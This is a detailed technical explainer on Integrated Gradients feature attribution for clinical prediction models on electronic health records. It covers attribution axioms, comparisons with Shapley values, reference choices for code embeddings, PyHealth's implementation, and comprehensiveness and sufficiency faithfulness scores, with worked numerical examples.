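Analytic functions, such as a network of sigmoids, match their Taylor series near every point. "ReLU networks" are feedforward networks that combine analytic layers with ReLU or max operations, considered only where Integrated Gradients is defined. Proportionality requires that if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values. Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one function is at least as steep in feature j as another is in feature i, everywhere between the reference and the input, then j gets at least as much credit per unit of change in the first function as i gets in the second.

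All of these are easier to dispute than the dummy axiom. Proportionality makes sense when every feature is a sum of money, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for a model's inputs. The exponent rule is more appealing. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101, while Shapley values give each feature half. All four results assume that the reference input has already been chosen, so they don't help anyone choose it.

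The phrase "wherever Integrated Gradients is defined" excludes some simple cases. For max(x₁, x₂), the whole straight path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) lies on the function's kink, so the partial derivatives don't exist anywhere along it. Lerma and Lucas show that the 2017 proof of completeness doesn't cover this case, and they restore the result by assuming that the function is differentiable at almost every point of the path itself.

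Attributions can also change abruptly near the kink. All the credit goes to x₁ at (1, 0.99) but to x₂ at (0.99, 1), so two nearly identical patients could get opposite explanations. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that this can't happen when the gradient changes gradually. If no slope exceeds M and the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the attribution of a feature with range w changes by at most M + wL/2 per unit of change in the input.

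### Why Shapley values are also "unique"

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) describes Shapley values as the only attribution method with four properties: efficiency (another name for completeness), symmetry, uninformativeness (dummy) and additivity. Both uniqueness claims can be true because they concern different objects. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 theorem applies to a game in which each player is either present or absent and every group S of players has a known value v(S). A clinical model has no such values, so someone has to decide what it predicts when only some of the features are "present". Each choice produces a different game with its own unique solution.

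Sundararajan and Najmi compare several of these decisions. Baseline Shapley sets the absent features to their reference values. Conditional-expectation Shapley averages the model's output over all the records in the data that share the patient's values for the features in S. This second method can assign credit to a feature that the model never uses. Suppose the model is y², the patient has x = 5 and y = 5, and no other record contains either value. Everyone else has x = 1, and their y is 1 or 2 equally often, so the average output is about 2.5. Either of the patient's values is enough to identify the patient, so conditional-expectation Shapley gives each feature 11.25, while Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients give x zero.

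They found the same effect in real data on 442 people with diabetes. Their linear model ignored seven of the ten features, but conditional-expectation Shapley still gave those features non-zero attributions. That is misleading for an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a patient's sex. It is sensible for someone who wants to know how much a patient's sex helps predict the model's output, since sex may correlate with features that the model does use. But the answer to that depends partly on how features correlate among the patients, whereas Integrated Gradients describes only the model.

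Baseline Shapley is the closer method to Integrated Gradients, because it uses the same input, model and reference. If the reference and the input are opposite corners of a box, Baseline Shapley averages over all the routes from the reference to the input along the edges, switching one feature at a time, while Integrated Gradients follows the diagonal. If one splits each feature's change into m small steps and treats every step as a separate player, the Shapley values approach Integrated Gradients as m grows, provided the function is smooth.

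The function (x₁ + x₂)³ equals 216 at (5, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients attributes 180 to x₁ and 36 to x₂, the same 5:1 ratio as their values. Baseline Shapley attributes 170 to x₁ and 46 to x₂, because it averages what each feature adds when it is switched from its baseline value first (125 for x₁ and 1 for x₂) and second (215 for x₁ and 91 for x₂).

Demand monotonicity, the axiom that favours Baseline Shapley, requires that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never reduces its attribution. Integrated Gradients violates it on min(x₁, x₂). With x₂ = 3 and a zero reference, x₁ gets an attribution of 2 when it equals 2, because it is the smaller of the two throughout the path. When x₁ rises to 4, x₂ becomes the smaller one, so x₁ gets 0. Baseline Shapley splits the minimum equally in both cases, so the attribution of x₁ rises from 1 to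 1.5. Sundararajan and colleagues, who discuss a similar example, call the preference for either answer "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers.

For images, Sundararajan and Najmi expect Baseline Shapley to produce less realistic intermediate inputs than Integrated Gradients, with patches of the photograph mixed into black. For yes-or-no medical findings, Baseline Shapley seems to have the advantage because it runs the model only on findings that are fully present or fully absent, though some combinations may never occur in a patient.

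### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* that, for reasonably rich classes of models, any complete and linear method can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether slightly increasing a feature would raise the prediction. Integrated Gradients and SHAP are both complete and linear. With such models, a doctor therefore can't rely on a positive attribution for creatinine to tell whether a slightly higher creatinine would raise a patient's predicted risk.

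An example with one feature shows why. Let x be a rescaled laboratory value, with a reference of 0 and a patient at 1. In model A, the risk is 0.3x. In model B, the risk rises steadily from 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.8, then falls with a slope of −1, passing through 0.3 at x = 1. Both models output 0 at the reference and 0.3 for the patient, so every complete method gives x an attribution of 0.3 in both, even though a slight increase in x raises the risk in model A and lowers it in model B.

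Linearity makes this problem worse when there are more features. One can add to any model's logit a function of creatinine that is 0 at the reference and levels off at 0.2 well before the patient's value, then subtract a function of lactate with the same shape. The two changes cancel near the patient, so the new model gives exactly the same outputs there as the old one. But linearity, dummy and completeness together raise creatinine's attribution by 0.2 and lower lactate's by 0.2. Larger additions could reverse their ranking. The attributions reflect a real difference between the models, for instance on patients with high creatinine and normal lactate, but this doesn't help a doctor who asked about small changes in this patient.

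The theorem concerns an analyst who answers a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near an input by looking only at the attributions. The analyst has one worst-case success rate across models for which the true answer is yes, and another across models for which it is no. These two rates sum to at most 1, which a coin flip already achieves. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the inputs are continuous, that the reference lies outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any piecewise-linear behaviour near the input with any other behaviour farther away. Neural networks easily meet the last condition.

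Linear models don't meet the theorem's condition. Their attribution is the weight times the distance from the reference, so anyone who knows the distance can calculate the effect of a small change. The theorem also describes the worst case, and one defence of Integrated Gradients is that training may rarely produce a network like model B. That is possible, but it is an empirical claim that the axioms don't support. A better defence is to choose the reference to suit the question. If the reference is yesterday's creatinine and everything else stays fixed, completeness makes the attribution equal to the change in predicted risk since yesterday.

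Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, but the theorem shows that the model's local behaviour can't be inferred from those two properties. Sarpong and Commey's summary, that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, is therefore not quite right. Once the question is specific, Bilodeau and colleagues propose answering it by brute force, running the model on the altered inputs and observing its outputs. For one laboratory value, this takes a few predictions, fewer than the 50 gradient calls of a typical attribution.

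*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a machine-checked proof of a different limit. When features carry nearly the same information, no ranking can be both faithful to each model and stable across equally good models, unless it is allowed to leave those features tied. Suppose two equally accurate mortality models differ only in that one relies more on creatinine and the other more on urea, a second marker of kidney function. A faithful ranking must change from one model to the other, so it can't be stable. This doesn't affect an audit of one particular model, where only that model's reliance matters, but it is a problem for anyone who reads a single model's ranking as a list of what matters in the disease.

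### Axioms and the effect of removing a feature

A proof can guarantee that attributions obey stated rules for a stated class of functions and a given reference. The axioms settle only in special cases whether the top-ranked features are also the ones whose removal changes the prediction most. For example, if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, Integrated Gradients gives each feature exactly the drop in output from resetting it to its reference value.

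When features interact, the guarantee no longer holds. For the function min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4x₃, with all three findings present and a reference of zero, Integrated Gradients gives x₁, x₂ and x₃ scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, and every axiom in the 2017 argument holds. Yet removing x₁ alone changes nothing, because x₂ keeps the first term at its maximum, while removing x₃, the lowest-ranked feature, lowers the output by 0.4. The ranking does identify the most influential pair, since removing x₁ and x₂ together lowers the output by 1, more than removing any other pair. Determining how often a trained mortality model behaves like this requires removing entries from real records and measuring the change in its output.

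## Using Integrated Gradients on medical codes through embeddings

Integrated Gradients runs the model at points between the reference and the real input. For a creatinine of 3.2 mg/dL, those points are other creatinine levels. A diagnosis code has no such intermediate values, because the number that identifies it is only a row number in the embedding table.

PyHealth's documentation gives the example of a type 2 diabetes code at index 245. The reference is index 0, the padding code that fills up short records so that all records in a batch have the same length. Four equal steps from 0 to 245 land on 61.25, 122.5, 183.75 and 245. The table has no row 61.25, so the lookup fails. Rounding to row 61 would avoid the error, but that row might hold the code for a fracture, which isn't a meaningful intermediate point between padding and diabetes.

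### Interpolating the embeddings

The remedy is to start the path one layer further in, after the network has replaced each code with its embedding:

1. Look up the embedding eⱼ of the code at each position j in the record.
2. Choose a reference embedding e′ⱼ for each position.
3. Calculate Integrated Gradients as before, with every number in every embedding as a separate feature. The path moves all positions from e′ⱼ to eⱼ together.
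4. Add up the attributions of the numbers that belong to the same code.

With k counting the dimensions of the embedding, the attribution of the code at position j is

Aⱼ = Σₖ (eⱼₖ − e′ⱼₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂eⱼₖ dα

These totals still satisfy completeness. They also don't depend on the orientation of the embedding space, which is arbitrary. Rotating the space and adjusting the next layer to undo the rotation would change the attributions of individual dimensions, but not the predictions or each code's total.

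Implementation invariance, another of the axioms, guarantees less for medical codes. It requires equal attributions only for networks that agree on every input, including the points between codes, which no patient's record can produce. Suppose that u₁ and u₂ measure how far two codes have moved from the reference (0) to their own embeddings (1), and that one network computes u₁u₂ and another u₁²u₂. The networks agree on every patient's record, because each code is then either fully at its reference or fully present. Yet Integrated Gradients splits the output evenly in the first network and two to one in the second, because the attributions depend partly on how each network behaves at the points in between.

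### A worked example

For example, a model might add the embeddings of two codes and compute the logit w·(e₁ + e₂), with w = (1, 2), e₁ = (1, 0.5) and e₂ = (0.5, −0.5). The first code contributes 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 to the logit, and the second contributes 1 × 0.5 + 2 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The logit is therefore 1.5, and the sigmoid turns it into a probability of 0.818.

With the zero vector as the reference at both positions, the logit is 0 and the probability is 0.5, which leaves 0.318 to divide. Since the model applies a sigmoid to a weighted sum, each number in the embeddings gets a share proportional to its part of the change in the logit:

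| Code | First dimension | Second dimension | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.212 | +0.212 | +0.423 |
| 2 | +0.106 | −0.212 | −0.106 |

The attributions sum to 0.318 before rounding. The first code has four times the influence of the second.

With (0.5, 0.25) as the reference at both positions, each reference vector contributes 1 to the logit, so the reference prediction is 0.881, higher than the patient's own. The attributions now sum to −0.063, with +0.126 for the first code and −0.190 for the second, which is now the more influential.

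Both answers are correct. The first compares the patient's codes with vectors that add nothing to the logit, and the second compares them with a pair of codes that each raise the risk. In this model, the second code's score is larger in magnitude than the first's when the reference vector's own contribution to the logit exceeds 0.75, but the first code always has the higher signed score. Sorting codes by absolute value, as one of PyHealth's usage examples does to find the "most important features", is therefore more sensitive to the choice of reference than looking only for codes that raise the risk.

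### Details of PyHealth's implementation

PyHealth follows the steps above and attributes the logit, so on the worked example with a zero reference it would return 2 and −0.5. By default it divides the path into 50 steps and averages the gradients at all 51 points, including both ends. For the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, this gives an attribution of 0.98, closer to the exact value of 1 than the 0.96 from 50 right-hand steps.

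The default reference for a code is the unknown-code token, at index 1, which represents any code outside the model's vocabulary. A comment in one usage example wrongly describes a zero reference as the default. If a user supplies zeros as the reference for the codes, the model uses the embedding of index 0, the padding code, which isn't necessarily a vector of zeros.

Continuous features can be interpolated before they are embedded. PyHealth interpolates the raw values, has the model embed each intermediate value, and returns an attribution for each raw number. The default reference value for these features is 0.01. If a hospital has standardised its laboratory values so that 0 is the average, 0.01 represents an ordinary patient. For creatinine in mg/dL, 0.01 is far below any level a patient would have, so the attribution to creatinine covers the whole change from an impossible value to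 the patient's actual one.

Along the path, the software changes the codes and the continuous values but not the mask, which marks the positions that hold a real entry. The reference is therefore a record of the same length in which every code is unknown. Suppose a model predicts higher risk for a longer list of diagnoses, whatever those diagnoses are. For a patient with 40 codes, the reference has 40 unknown codes, so the model's prediction for the reference already includes the effect of length. Integrated Gradients then attributes none of that effect to the codes, even if it explains most of the patient's predicted risk.

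### Four references for a code

| Reference | What it represents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | A code without content | Usually no code has this embedding |
| Padding code | An empty position | The network normally skips such positions |
| Unknown-code token | An entry that the model can't identify | Its embedding may have had little training |
| Mean embedding | A typical entry | It usually matches no code |

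The zero vector is a simple baseline that isn't biased towards any code, but if it never appeared in training, the network's prediction for it may not be neutral. The padding code already represents an empty position, but the network usually ignores padded positions. If the mask still marks the position as occupied, the network has to process an embedding that it always skipped in training.

The unknown-code token avoids this, because the model can treat it as an ordinary entry. How meaningful its embedding is depends on the training data. If developers build the vocabulary from the training records, unknown codes are rare or absent, and the embedding may stay close to its random starting values.

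The mean embedding lies in the middle of the embeddings of the codes in the training data. If those embeddings scatter evenly around zero, it equals the zero vector. Unlike expected gradients, using the mean embedding as the baseline averages the references before computing any attributions. For a nonlinear model, the prediction at the mean embedding isn't the average prediction, so the attributions don't add up to the difference between this patient's predicted risk and the average across patients.

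### Group-sparse Integrated Gradients

Amirahmadi, Etminani and Ohlsson (2026), in *Group-Sparse Manifold-Aware Integrated Gradients for Multimodal Transformers on EHR Trajectories*, tested the mean embedding. They argue that Integrated Gradients lacks a principled reference for code sequences and spreads attributions over so many codes that the result is hard to read.

For the first, they average the input embeddings over the validation set, which is meant to keep the interpolated points close to typical sequences. They tried this on two cohorts, predicting new heart failure in MIMIC-IV and early death in MDC, the Malmö Diet and Cancer study from Sweden. In both, comprehensiveness went up, meaning that removing the top-ranked codes lowered the predicted probability more, and sufficiency went down, meaning that keeping only those codes lowered it less. The reference can thus affect how well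 a ranking picks out the codes whose removal changes the prediction, as well as how one interprets the numbers.

To address the second complaint, group-sparse Integrated Gradients keeps the straight line but changes where it samples points along it. Instead of evenly spaced fractions α, it uses α = t^θ with evenly spaced t. With θ = 2, half of the points lie in the first quarter of the line. For each patient, the method uses the θ that minimises the ℓ2,1 norm of the attributions. This norm is the sum of the lengths of the codes' attribution vectors, where each length is the square root of the sum of squares across the embedding dimensions. In the worked example with a zero reference, the lengths are 0.299 and 0.237, so the norm is 0.536.

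Amirahmadi and colleagues report that choosing θ this way cut the norm by 9–18%, with negligible change in comprehensiveness and sufficiency. That is a modest gain, and because the norm isn't a count of codes, a clinician can't tell from this figure how much shorter the list becomes.

The gain is also slightly puzzling, because the schedule does not change the exact integral. Changing variables from α to t multiplies the gradient by θt^(θ−1), and the integral is the same for every θ. Any difference must come from the finite sum. Either the numerical error varies with θ, or the sum omits that factor and so gives extra weight to the parts of the line where the points are closer together.

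The second possibility could matter a lot. In the earlier model, one feature raises the logit by 5 over the first half of the line and another raises it by 6 over the second half. With θ = 2, about 71% of the points fall in the first half. A plain average of the gradients then gives 7.1 and 3.5 instead of 5 and 6, which reverses the ranking and breaks completeness. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency barely changed on the two cohorts, so the rankings there can't have changed in ways that these scores detect.

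### Paths that stay closer to real codes

Even with a mean embedding as the reference, the points on the line between it and the input embedding don't match any real code. Language researchers have the same problem with words, and two of their methods can also be used for medical codes.

Discretized Integrated Gradients, which Sanyal and Ren proposed in 2021, replaces the straight line with a chain of points near the embeddings of real words. It starts at the input word and searches the nearest neighbours for one that lies towards the reference. It then shifts the neighbour's embedding slightly, so that every dimension keeps moving in one direction, and repeats the search from there. For acute kidney failure, the chain might pass through other kidney codes. Finally, the method multiplies the gradients by the steps along the chain and adds up the results.

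The steps depend on where real codes lie, so some are large, and the sum can miss the correct total by more than it would with small steps along a straight line. Each code also follows its own chain, so an intermediate record can be a combination that no patient has, even if every code in it is close to a real one.

Sequential Integrated Gradients, which Enguehard proposed in 2023, moves one word at a time. It moves the word in a straight line from a mask token, which marks a hidden word, to the word's own embedding. The rest of the sentence stays unchanged, so the model always receives the true context. In a patient's record, the method would move acute kidney failure from the mask to its embedding while keeping diabetes, pneumonia and all the other codes fixed.

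By completeness, the total that Sequential Integrated Gradients gives one code is F(x) minus the prediction with that code at its reference. Occlusion computes the same total if it uses the same replacement, which makes the method look less novel. In the worked example with a zero reference, the totals are +0.440 and −0.063. They sum to 0.377, but the two predictions differ by 0.318. Sequential Integrated Gradients also fails on min(1, x₁ + x₂) as occlusion does, giving both findings zero attribution.

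It also takes far more computation than occlusion. With 50 steps per code, a record with a thousand entries takes 50,000 gradient calls, whereas occlusion gets the same totals from 1,001 predictions. The extra computation only splits each total among embedding dimensions, which a clinician has no use for.

### From one patient to a population

Most clinical researchers who use Integrated Gradients want to know which codes matter across many patients, but the method attributes one prediction at a time. They have to combine thousands of individual attributions into one list, and five recent studies each do this differently.

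*Explainable Transformer Models for Clinical Prediction Tasks on Structured Electronic Health Records* (Du, Adamek and colleagues, 2026) presents BERT-LER, a Transformer that draws on a database of 75 million patients. One of its tasks is to predict whether a patient will lose control of their asthma within a year. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling* (Zheng, Khan and colleagues, 2025) uses diagnoses and prescriptions from the US Veterans Affairs health system to predict pancreatic cancer. *PANCDetect* (Jin, Guo and colleagues, 2025) predicts the same disease using a commercial database with 113,518 cases.

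The last two studies apply the method to clinical notes. In *Comparison of Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches for Predicting Clinical Deterioration*, Kotula, Martin and colleagues (2025) extract medical terms from notes to predict death or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. In *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) use a language model to read admission notes and predict death in hospital.

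| Study | Reference input | How patients' attributions become one list | Support offered for the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Zero vector for most codes; others for demographics and laboratory values | Average per code, scaled down for rare codes | Medical literature; two other models |
| Zheng and colleagues | "Uninformative", with no further detail | How often a code is in a record's top 10%, relative to how often it occurs | Medical literature |
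| Jin and colleagues | Zero vector | Combined scores over all inputs | Epidemiological studies |
| Kotula and colleagues | Not specified | Sum over patients and times, scaled up for rare terms | None reported |
| Gao and colleagues | Methods section names none | Highest-scoring word pieces, with common words set aside | One clinical expert's assessment |

Only Du and colleagues adapt the reference to the kind of entry. Age, gender, race and ethnicity always come at the start of a record, so a model may learn that those positions are always filled. A zero vector there would then be an anomaly rather than a neutral starting point, and it would inflate the scores. They instead use the average embedding of each category, which for gender is the average of "male", "female" and "unknown".

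BERT-LER handles laboratory results in a third way, representing each result as the sum of two embeddings, one for the test and one for the population decile of its value. The reference for the decile embedding is the middle of the range, so this embedding contributes nothing when the result is at the median. The attribution covers the sum, so it mixes the result's value with the fact that someone ordered the test. Du and colleagues warn about this because doctors order some tests mainly for inpatients.

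Jin and colleagues describe their reference, the zero vector, as the absence of any clinical information. But their model gets each code's embedding by running the code's written description through OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. OpenAI scales these embeddings to length 1, so no description has an embedding of zero, and every point between the reference and a code's embedding is shorter than any embedding the model was trained on.

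The way patients' attributions are combined into a population score can change the ranking as much as the choice of reference does. BERT-LER multiplies a code's average attribution by 1 − k/n, where n is the number of times the code occurs and k is a minimum the user chooses. If n is below k, the score is 0. Kotula and colleagues add up a term's attributions over 5,000 patients and multiply the sum by log(N/d), where N is the number of patients and d is the number whose notes contain the term.

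Suppose that one code occurs in 60 of 5,000 patients, once each, with an average attribution of 0.10, and another occurs in 3,000 with an average of 0.02. With k = 30, the first formula gives the rare code 0.05 and the common code 0.0198, so the rare code ranks higher. The second gives them 26.5 and 30.6, so the common code ranks higher, even though the logarithm in this formula favours rare codes. The common code's summed attribution is ten times as large, and the logarithm doesn't quite offset that. The same attributions can therefore produce opposite rankings, depending on the formula.

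Zheng and colleagues count how often a code's score is in the top tenth of a record and divide by how often the code occurs. This is less sensitive to a few extreme scores, but it ignores how large each score is. They applied it to the 1,000 highest and 1,000 lowest predicted risks in their training data, so the results describe confident predictions and may not apply to borderline patients, for whom a doctor would most want an explanation. One reason they give for choosing these predictions is that "we would expect the attributions to look reasonable".

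A population list also splits some drugs and words into several entries. Albuterol, a common asthma inhaler, appears in BERT-LER under several drug codes, each with its own attribution, and Du and colleagues advise reading these together. The heart-failure model breaks "extubated" into three fragments, none of which means anything to a clinician. Because attributions are additive, it would be easy to sum them across a word's fragments or a drug's codes within each patient, and this would make the lists more useful.

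### What agreement with known risk factors can show

The lists of top predictors mostly look sensible. BERT-LER's top predictors of worsening asthma include severity codes, frequent use of albuterol, combination inhalers and obesity. For pancreatic cancer, Jin and colleagues found that type 2 diabetes ranked first and diseases of the pancreas second at every prediction window from 6 to 60 months. Zheng and colleagues found that hypertension ranked first among diagnoses, diabetes second and acute pancreatitis fourth. The highest-scoring terms for predicting deterioration on the ward include "nothing by mouth", chemotherapy and dialysis.

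None of this tests faithfulness. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their validation is qualitative and leave a quantitative test of faithfulness or stability to future work. The main texts of the two pancreatic cancer studies and the ward study report no such test either. Jin and colleagues overstate their evidence when they call earlier epidemiological findings "strong external evidence" for their attributions.

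Agreement with the literature can't show that Integrated Gradients has found what the network relies on, because a method that doesn't use the model at all could agree just as well. Such a method could count how often each code occurs in patients with and without pancreatic cancer and rank the codes by the difference. Diabetes and pancreatitis would come out near the top, and the list would match the literature at least as well as an attribution does. BERT-LER's agreement with two other models has the same limitation, because all three learned from the same patients and the strongest signals in the data would probably appear in each model's list.

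Agreement with the published literature is also an easy test to pass. BERT-LER has about 153,500 codes, and a search will find published links to asthma for many of them. Metformin, a diabetes drug, ranks fifth among medications in the Veterans Affairs model. In their introduction, Zheng and colleagues cite evidence that metformin lowers the risk of pancreatic cancer. In their results, they treat its high rank as a sign of diabetes, which raises the risk. Both may be true, but then the literature would have supported the attribution whether metformin raised or lowered the predicted risk.

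The heart-failure study shows how researchers can select for plausibility before anyone judges the list of tokens. The highest-scoring tokens included "in", "to" and "with", which Gao and colleagues set aside because such words have little power to separate patients by prognosis. Their clinical expert then interpreted terms such as "failure", "pain" and "pneumonia". Removing the common words makes the list easier to read, but they were more informative than the terms that remained. If the network does respond to "in" and "to", that is a fault worth knowing about, and if it doesn't, the attributions are wrong.

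Agreement has some value as a check for gross errors. If a programmer had shifted every code by one row in the table, the top predictors would make no medical sense and a doctor would notice. A list of top predictors can also expose problems in the data if the reader asks whether a code should be there at all, as well as whether it makes medical sense.

In BERT-LER's asthma list, for example, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) ranks high. Du and colleagues explain that COPD overlaps with asthma and makes severe attacks more likely. But their protocol excluded patients with evidence of COPD before the prediction date, and the model gets no data from after that date, so the code should hardly appear in these records. Perhaps the exclusion rule required more than a single code, or missed some variants. Because the medical explanation is reasonable, readers may not ask how those patients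 got into the study.

In the ward study, Kotula and colleagues computed attributions for the simplest of their models that used notes. That model also had the lowest area under the precision-recall curve (a measure of how well a model finds rare outcomes), at 0.158, compared with 0.199 for a model that used no notes. Even a perfectly faithful list of its top terms would be little help in understanding the model a hospital would prefer to install.

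Du and colleagues got a better clue to what BERT-LER uses without attributions, by training a version that was given the laboratory tests each patient had but not the results. Its score for separating patients who would lose control of their asthma from those who wouldn't, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.682 to 0.676, well within the margin of error. For predicting anaemia, the score fell from 0.910 to 0.787. The asthma model therefore seems to gain little from laboratory values, so the paper's detailed physiological explanations of its laboratory attributions concern a small part of its performance.

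An attribution that disagrees with the literature is just as hard to interpret. BERT-LER strongly associates hydroxyurea with anaemia, but Du and colleagues found limited published support for this. Doctors prescribe hydroxyurea for sickle-cell disease, among other conditions, so the network may be using the drug to identify patients who are already anaemic. In that case the attribution is faithful, but it isn't evidence of how the drug affects a patient's blood.

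## How removal-based faithfulness scores are calculated

To calculate a removal-based score, researchers remove the features that an attribution method ranks highest, run the model again, and measure how far the prediction falls. The fall should be large if the model relied on those features. This avoids the main weakness of comparing a list of top predictors with the medical literature, which is that someone has to judge whether the ranking makes medical sense.

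### From pixels to patient records

The idea began with images. In one experiment, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* takes handwritten 3s and finds the pixels that count most against classifying them as 8s. Flipping enough of these pixels makes the classifier classify the 3 as an 8.

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended pixel flipping to colour photographs. They divide an image into regions of 9 × 9 pixels, rank the regions by attribution, and replace them with random pixel values, starting with the highest-ranked. After 100 regions, 15.7% of the image is gone. Their score is the average fall in the output f:

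AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], for k from 0 to L

Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k replacements, and L is the total number of replacements. AOPC, short for "area over the perturbation curve", averages the result over all images. The name refers to a plot of f against k, where the sum measures the area between the curve and its starting height. A ranking that puts the important regions first makes the curve drop early, which gives a large area.

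Samek and colleagues also removed regions in random order for comparison. On one of their three datasets, the plain gradient method did worse than the random order.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) adapted the procedure to text. It is a benchmark of seven language datasets in which people have marked the passages that support each answer. Comparing a model's top-ranked words with those passages measures plausibility. The paper also proposed two scores, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, to measure faithfulness. Clinical researchers now use both, with diagnosis codes and laboratory values in place of words.

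### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on the full input x. Let T be the top q% of features according to the attribution method. Then

comprehensiveness at q = p(x) − p(x without T)

sufficiency at q = p(x) − p(T alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model's confidence in its prediction drops sharply without the top features. Low sufficiency is good because the top features alone are then enough to preserve the prediction. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low score means that the features suffice. Either score can be negative if the altered input makes the model more confident than the original did.

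The result depends on q, so researchers average over a set B of cut-offs:

COMP = 1/|B| × Σ [p(x) − p(x without T)], summed over the cut-offs q in B

SUFF = 1/|B| × Σ [p(x) − p(T alone)], summed in the same way

DeYoung and colleagues use cut-offs of 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% and also call these averages AOPC. They include a term for k = 0, as Samek and colleagues do, and so divide by six instead of five. For comprehensiveness that term is zero, because nothing has been removed, so their formula gives five sixths of the average above. For sufficiency, a literal reading of k = 0 means keeping nothing, which adds a term that is the same for every ranking. These differences don't change which of two rankings scores better on either measure, but they mean that scores from different papers may not be comparable.

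A bigger difference is how papers describe sufficiency. Fan and colleagues call it the drop "when removing features deemed irrelevant", which could mean removing the lowest-ranked features first. Removing the bottom 80% is the same as keeping the top 20%, provided no features tie at the boundary. But the results differ if the same percentage is used for removing as for keeping, because removing the bottom 1% leaves nearly the whole record, while keeping the top 1% leaves almost nothing. Of ERASER's five cut-offs, only 50% gives the same altered input under both readings.

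### A worked example

Consider a logistic model of in-hospital death with a bias of −1 and five codes, whose weights are A 2, B 1, C 0.5, D 0 and E −0.5. A patient has all five, so the logit is 2 and the predicted probability is 0.881. One attribution method ranks A first and B second. Another ranks B first and C second. With cut-offs of 20% and 40%, the scores depend on the top one and the top two codes:

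| Ranking | Cut-off | Probability without the top codes | Fall | Probability with only the top codes | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 20% | 0.500 | 0.381 | 0.731 | 0.150 |
| A, B | 40% | 0.269 | 0.612 | 0.881 | 0 |
| B, C | 20% | 0.731 | 0.150 | 0.500 | 0.381 |
| B, C | 40% | 0.622 | 0.258 | 0.622 | 0.258 |

The ranking A, B has a comprehensiveness of 0.496 and a sufficiency of 0.075. The ranking B, C is worse on both, with 0.204 and 0.320. If sufficiency were computed by removing the bottom 20% and 40%, the full order A, B, C, D, E would score −0.043 instead of 0.075, because removing E raises the predicted risk.

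Fan and colleagues multiply comprehensiveness by (1 − sufficiency) to get a single number for comparing methods. The combined score is 0.459 for A, B and 0.139 for B, C.

A random ranking would score 0.167 on comprehensiveness and 0.406 on sufficiency, averaged over every possible order of the five codes. These averages give a combined score of 0.099. The ranking B, C scores higher than this even though it misses the most important code, so beating a random ranking is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

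When comprehensiveness is negative, the combined score improves as sufficiency gets worse. For example, a method with a comprehensiveness of −0.1 and a sufficiency of 0.2 gets −0.08, but if its sufficiency worsens to 0.5, it gets −0.05. This matters only for methods that have already failed because their top-ranked features lower the prediction on average.

### Only the order counts

With all codes absent as the reference, Integrated Gradients assigns the five codes 0.408, 0.204, 0.102, 0 and −0.102, which sum to 0.612, as completeness requires. A method that assigned 50 to A, 0.01 to B and 0 to the other three codes would get exactly the same scores at these cut-offs, because the scores use the attributions only to decide which features to remove.

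Completeness therefore doesn't improve Integrated Gradients' scores, even though it is central to the mathematical argument for the method. The scores also don't show whether A really matters twice as much as B.

The scores don't use the full ranking. With 100 features and ERASER's cut-offs, the features ranked 21st to 50th are always kept or removed together, so reordering them doesn't change the scores. The same is true of the features ranked below 50th. A clinician who reads only the top five features would want to know whether they are in the right order, but within the top five, the scores depend only on which feature comes first and which four come next.

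When features duplicate each other, the two scores can favour different rankings. Take the earlier function min(1, x₁ + x₂) + 0.4x₃, in which x₁ and x₂ are duplicates. With all three findings present and cut-offs of one third and two thirds, the average falls in output are:

| Ranking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| x₃, x₁, x₂ | 0.4 | 0.5 |

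Integrated Gradients produces the first ranking. This ranking has the best comprehensiveness because the output falls furthest when both duplicates are removed. The second ranking has the best sufficiency because x₁ and x₃ alone reproduce the full output. Neither ranking is wrong. Medical records contain many such duplicates, such as a code for kidney failure alongside a high creatinine level.

### How the software computes the scores

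PyHealth (2025) introduced an evaluator for these scores in November 2025, on the grounds that most interpretability tools assume images or continuous features and offer no way to measure faithfulness. It can score any of the seven attribution methods that Wu and colleagues list for the toolkit. As of 23 November 2026, the code works as follows:

1. Run the model on the patient's record. For a yes-or-no model, take the probability of "yes", such as death in hospital.
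2. Apply a filter that decides whether to score this patient. The default filter drops everyone whose predicted probability is below 0.5.
3. If the filter marks the patient as a negative prediction, reverse the sign of every attribution.
4. For each cut-off (by default 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50%), find the top-ranked entries, separately for each type of input.
5. For comprehensiveness, remove those entries. For sufficiency, remove all the others.
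6. Run the model on the altered record and subtract its probability from the original one.
7. Average over the cut-offs, then over all patients who passed the filter.

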